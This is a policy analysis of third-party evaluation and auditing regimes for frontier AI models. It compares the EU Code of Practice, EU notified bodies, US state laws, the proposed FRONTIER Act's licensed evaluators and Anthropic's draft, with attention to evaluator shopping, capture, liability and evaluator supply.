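The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks developers of the most capable models to have independent external evaluators test those models for each serious risk, in addition to the developers' own tests. Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta declined, but signatories can use it to show that they meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act.

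Under the Code, a qualified evaluator should have expertise in the risk being tested and experience testing models, keep information secure, and agree to protect commercial secrets. But the developer decides who meets these criteria, and nobody licenses evaluators.

A developer can skip external evaluation of a risk only if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process, or if it searches early (for instance, through a public call lasting 20 business days) and cannot find a qualified evaluator. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

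The exception for failed searches is realistic, given how few qualified evaluators there are. It also rewards a half-hearted search, because a developer that offers a low fee or poor terms may find no evaluator willing to accept. The developer has to explain the lack of external evaluation in its report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, so preventing such searches depends largely on how critically the office reads the explanations.

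Under the Code, developers should also give outside researchers free access to the model after its release for further testing. Developers promise not to sue researchers who follow the rules, and can normally delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 business days. This is a useful check on the official evaluators because the researchers might find something the evaluators missed.

The AI Act classes AI systems with sensitive uses, such as hiring, credit scoring or medical devices, as "high-risk", and some of these need approval from a notified body before they may be sold. A national authority designates and monitors each notified body, but the system's provider chooses and pays it. Notified bodies must normally carry liability insurance. They can examine a system's technical documentation and training data, and can keep it off the market by refusing a certificate.

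Notified bodies assess only some high-risk AI systems. Providers of most high-risk systems outside regulated products, including hiring software, can assess their own compliance. The main exception is biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces, whose providers need a notified body if they have not fully followed the official technical standards. For AI inside a product such as a medical device, the rules for that product determine whether a notified body is involved.

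The EU therefore has formally approved assessors for the AI in a medical scanner but none for a frontier model that might help someone build a weapon. The difference makes some sense because frontier evaluators have no agreed standard to test against, and the breast implant scandal showed that official designation does not guarantee a competent check. The European Commission can still appoint independent experts to evaluate a frontier model on its behalf, and it can fine the developer for breaches of the Act.

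### American state laws

Illinois is the clearest example of a state that requires outside checks of frontier developers, through annual audits under SB 315. California's SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how much they used outside evaluators, but does not require them to use any.

Connecticut authorised a voluntary pilot in May 2026 in which the state sets safety outcomes, independent experts verify whether a product meets them, and participating companies earn a mark of trust they can show customers. Virginia ordered a study of the same model in April, according to Fathom.

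The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for catastrophic risk disclosure, third-party auditing, and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists the Illinois and California laws and New York's RAISE Act among the targets. Connecticut's pilot would probably survive because participation is voluntary. A federal rule would spare developers from a different audit in each state, but if that rule were weak, states could no longer compensate with stricter rules of their own.

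### The schemes compared

| | White House Accord | FRONTIER Act (IVOs) | Anthropic's October draft | EU Code of Practice | EU notified bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary; auditors due by December 31, 2026 | Bill in committee | Leaked draft, under revision | Voluntary, but linked to binding law | Binding law for some high-risk systems |
| Who selects the evaluator | The company | The developer, from licensed IVOs | The developer | The developer | The provider |
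| Who approves the evaluator | Nobody | Commerce Department | Nobody; evaluators register and certify themselves | Nobody; the Code lists qualifications | A national authority |
| Who pays | Not stated; presumably the company | Not stated; presumably the developer | The developer may, if the fee does not depend on the result | Not stated; usually the developer | The provider |
| What the evaluator may see | Not stated | Unredacted records, systems and staff | Models and company practices | "Appropriate" access to the model and information | Technical documents and data; the model itself if necessary |
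| Who receives the findings | Not stated; a board committee reviews compliance | Commerce and the developer; the public gets a redacted copy | Commerce, if a risk is imminent | The developer, which reports to the AI Office | The provider; authorities learn of refusals |
| What follows from a bad finding | Not stated | A required response; a possible suspension if the risk is imminent | Commerce may ask a court to block the model | The developer must reconsider the risk; the Commission can intervene | No certificate, so no sale |
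| Who is liable for a wrong finding | Ordinary law applies | The IVO is immune except for wilful misconduct | State liability law continues to apply | Ordinary law applies | National law applies; insurance normally required |

In every column, the organisation under review selects the evaluator. Licensing limits this choice but does not remove it, and none of these schemes assigns evaluators independently, as the pollution experiment in Gujarat did. Anthropic's June framework comes closest to an exception because of its pooled funding and its safeguard against evaluator shopping.

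### Whether a licence would stop shopping

Supporters of licensing argue that an open market without standards would reward lenient evaluators. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, quoted by Hashim, predicts that auditors under Anthropic's draft would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". A licence sets a minimum standard, and evaluators who could lose it have a reason to refuse clients who want favourable reports.

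The Foundation for American Innovation makes a more optimistic version of this argument. It expects licensing to create a market that attracts former AI company engineers, insurance specialists and staff from government safety institutes, each building a track record. The idea goes back to a 2023 proposal for "regulatory markets" by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic, in which the government sets the goals and licensed private regulators compete to meet them.

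A counterargument is that Gujarat's pollution auditors also needed certification and could lose it, yet many falsified their readings. A track record would also reveal little about an evaluator whose job is to prevent rare disasters. Suppose the clients of a strict IVO have a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year, and the clients of a lenient one have a 3% chance. After five years, the strict IVO has about a 95% chance of a clean record (0.99^5), and the lenient one about 86% (0.97^5). Developers would soon know which IVO was more lenient, but the regulator could hardly tell them apart by their records.

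The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this. The Under Secretary could order a fresh assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings, and would have to revoke the licence of an IVO whose approved models turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the IVO had spotted the problem and recommended a proper fix. That gives an IVO a good reason to report problems. But fresh assessments would happen only at the Under Secretary's discretion, whereas the Gujarat experiment re-checked auditors at random. Commerce could probably adopt random re-checks under the bill as written, and without them the threat to revoke a licence may not be very credible.

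Licensing therefore looks better than self-certification, but it would mainly exclude incompetent evaluators. Developers could still shop for the most lenient of the competent ones. Preventing that takes independent selection, regular re-checks, or both.

### Capture by the labs or by the government

Critics also fear that the labs would control the system meant to check them. The labs have most of the relevant expertise, have been writing their own policy plans, and would be the IVOs' only large customers. Mowshowitz warns that, under Anthropic's draft, an evaluator picked by the lab would probably be the government's only source of information inside the lab. If that evaluator kept quiet, Commerce would have little evidence to take to court.

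To guard against this, the FRONTIER Act would require applicants to show that they are independent of the industry and IVOs to disclose their sources of funding. Congress's own auditors would report every year on whether the market was independent. But the former lab engineers whom the Foundation for American Innovation hopes to attract may own shares in their old employers, and a strict independence rule could exclude many of the people best able to do the work.

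Licensing also gives the government power over evaluators, which it could misuse. An administration that favoured one developer, or disliked another, could refuse or threaten to withdraw a critical evaluator's licence. The bill provides for expert panels to advise on licences, but the Under Secretary makes the decision. That risk seems worth accepting if the reasons for each decision are public and an evaluator can challenge them in court. Anthropic's solution of giving Commerce no say over evaluators removes the risk of political interference, but it also removes any public check on their competence.

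### Legal protection for evaluators and developers

The FRONTIER Act would protect a licensed IVO from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed. The only exception would be for death or serious injury caused by the IVO's wilful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by "clear and convincing evidence". An IVO that had followed its legal obligations and the government's guidance could not be guilty of wilful misconduct.

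There is a good case for some protection, because no non-profit evaluator could pay for harm on the scale of a catastrophe, which the bill defines by the same thresholds as Anthropic's draft.

But this protection goes much further than necessary. An IVO that missed an anomaly as obvious as the one TÜV Rheinland overlooked would owe the victims nothing. Congress could instead cap an IVO's liability and require insurance up to the cap, so that carelessness would still carry a financial penalty. The immunity would also do nothing about accidents like Irregular's, because intrusions of that size fall far short of the bill's definition of a catastrophe.

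The bill would give developers no such immunity, so victims could still sue the company that built the model. Other plans do offer developers legal benefits. Fathom would make verification mandatory for catastrophic risks, but for ordinary harms to people and property it prefers a voluntary system in which companies that pass gain "legal clarity". Early versions of California's SB 813, from 2025, would have given developers of certified models some protection in lawsuits over injury or property damage.

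The argument for giving certified developers a legal shield is that a voluntary scheme needs a reward. An evaluation creates a written record of a developer's faults, which a plaintiff can use against it, so the developer may avoid evaluation unless certification helps it in court. The counterargument is that a shield would make the certificate more valuable to developers than the safety it stands for, giving them a strong reason to seek the easiest certificate and little reason to fix problems the evaluator missed.

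The worst outcome would be to give the evaluator immunity and also let the certificate shield the developer, because victims could then have nobody to sue. When the manufacturer of PIP implants went bankrupt, the women who had them could still sue the certifier, TÜV. Lower insurance premiums would be a safer reward for certification, because an insurer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to check whether the certificate is reliable.

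### Whether there are enough evaluators

Qualified evaluators are scarce, so the FRONTIER Act delays its main requirement. Very large developers would have to hire an IVO within a year of Commerce first licensing one that had capacity for a client. The licensing rules could take 180 days, so the requirement might not apply until about 18 months after enactment, even if Commerce issued a licence immediately afterwards. The first report could take another six months. If no suitable organisation applied for a licence, the requirement would never take effect.

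A single licence would also start the one-year countdown for every very large developer. If only one or two IVOs existed when the year ended, they could charge what they liked, and Commerce would find it hard to revoke a licence without leaving several developers unchecked. Irregular's customers seem to have had a similar problem, since they publicly supported a contractor they could not easily replace.

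However, assessing the top companies may not require many people. If six companies qualified and each needed a team of six, the size of METR's at Anthropic, the IVOs would need about 36 people. This is a rough estimate, and six people may be too few to assess a whole company, but even three times as many would be a small workforce for an industry of this size. The annual compliance audits for the wider group of large developers would take more people, though the work is less specialised.

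IVOs could also subcontract the most technical tests. This would spread scarce skills further, but if several IVOs relied on one contractor's test environment, a single fault would affect them all. To prevent this, Commerce could require subcontractors' environments to pass inspection too, and ask IVOs to disclose which ones they share.
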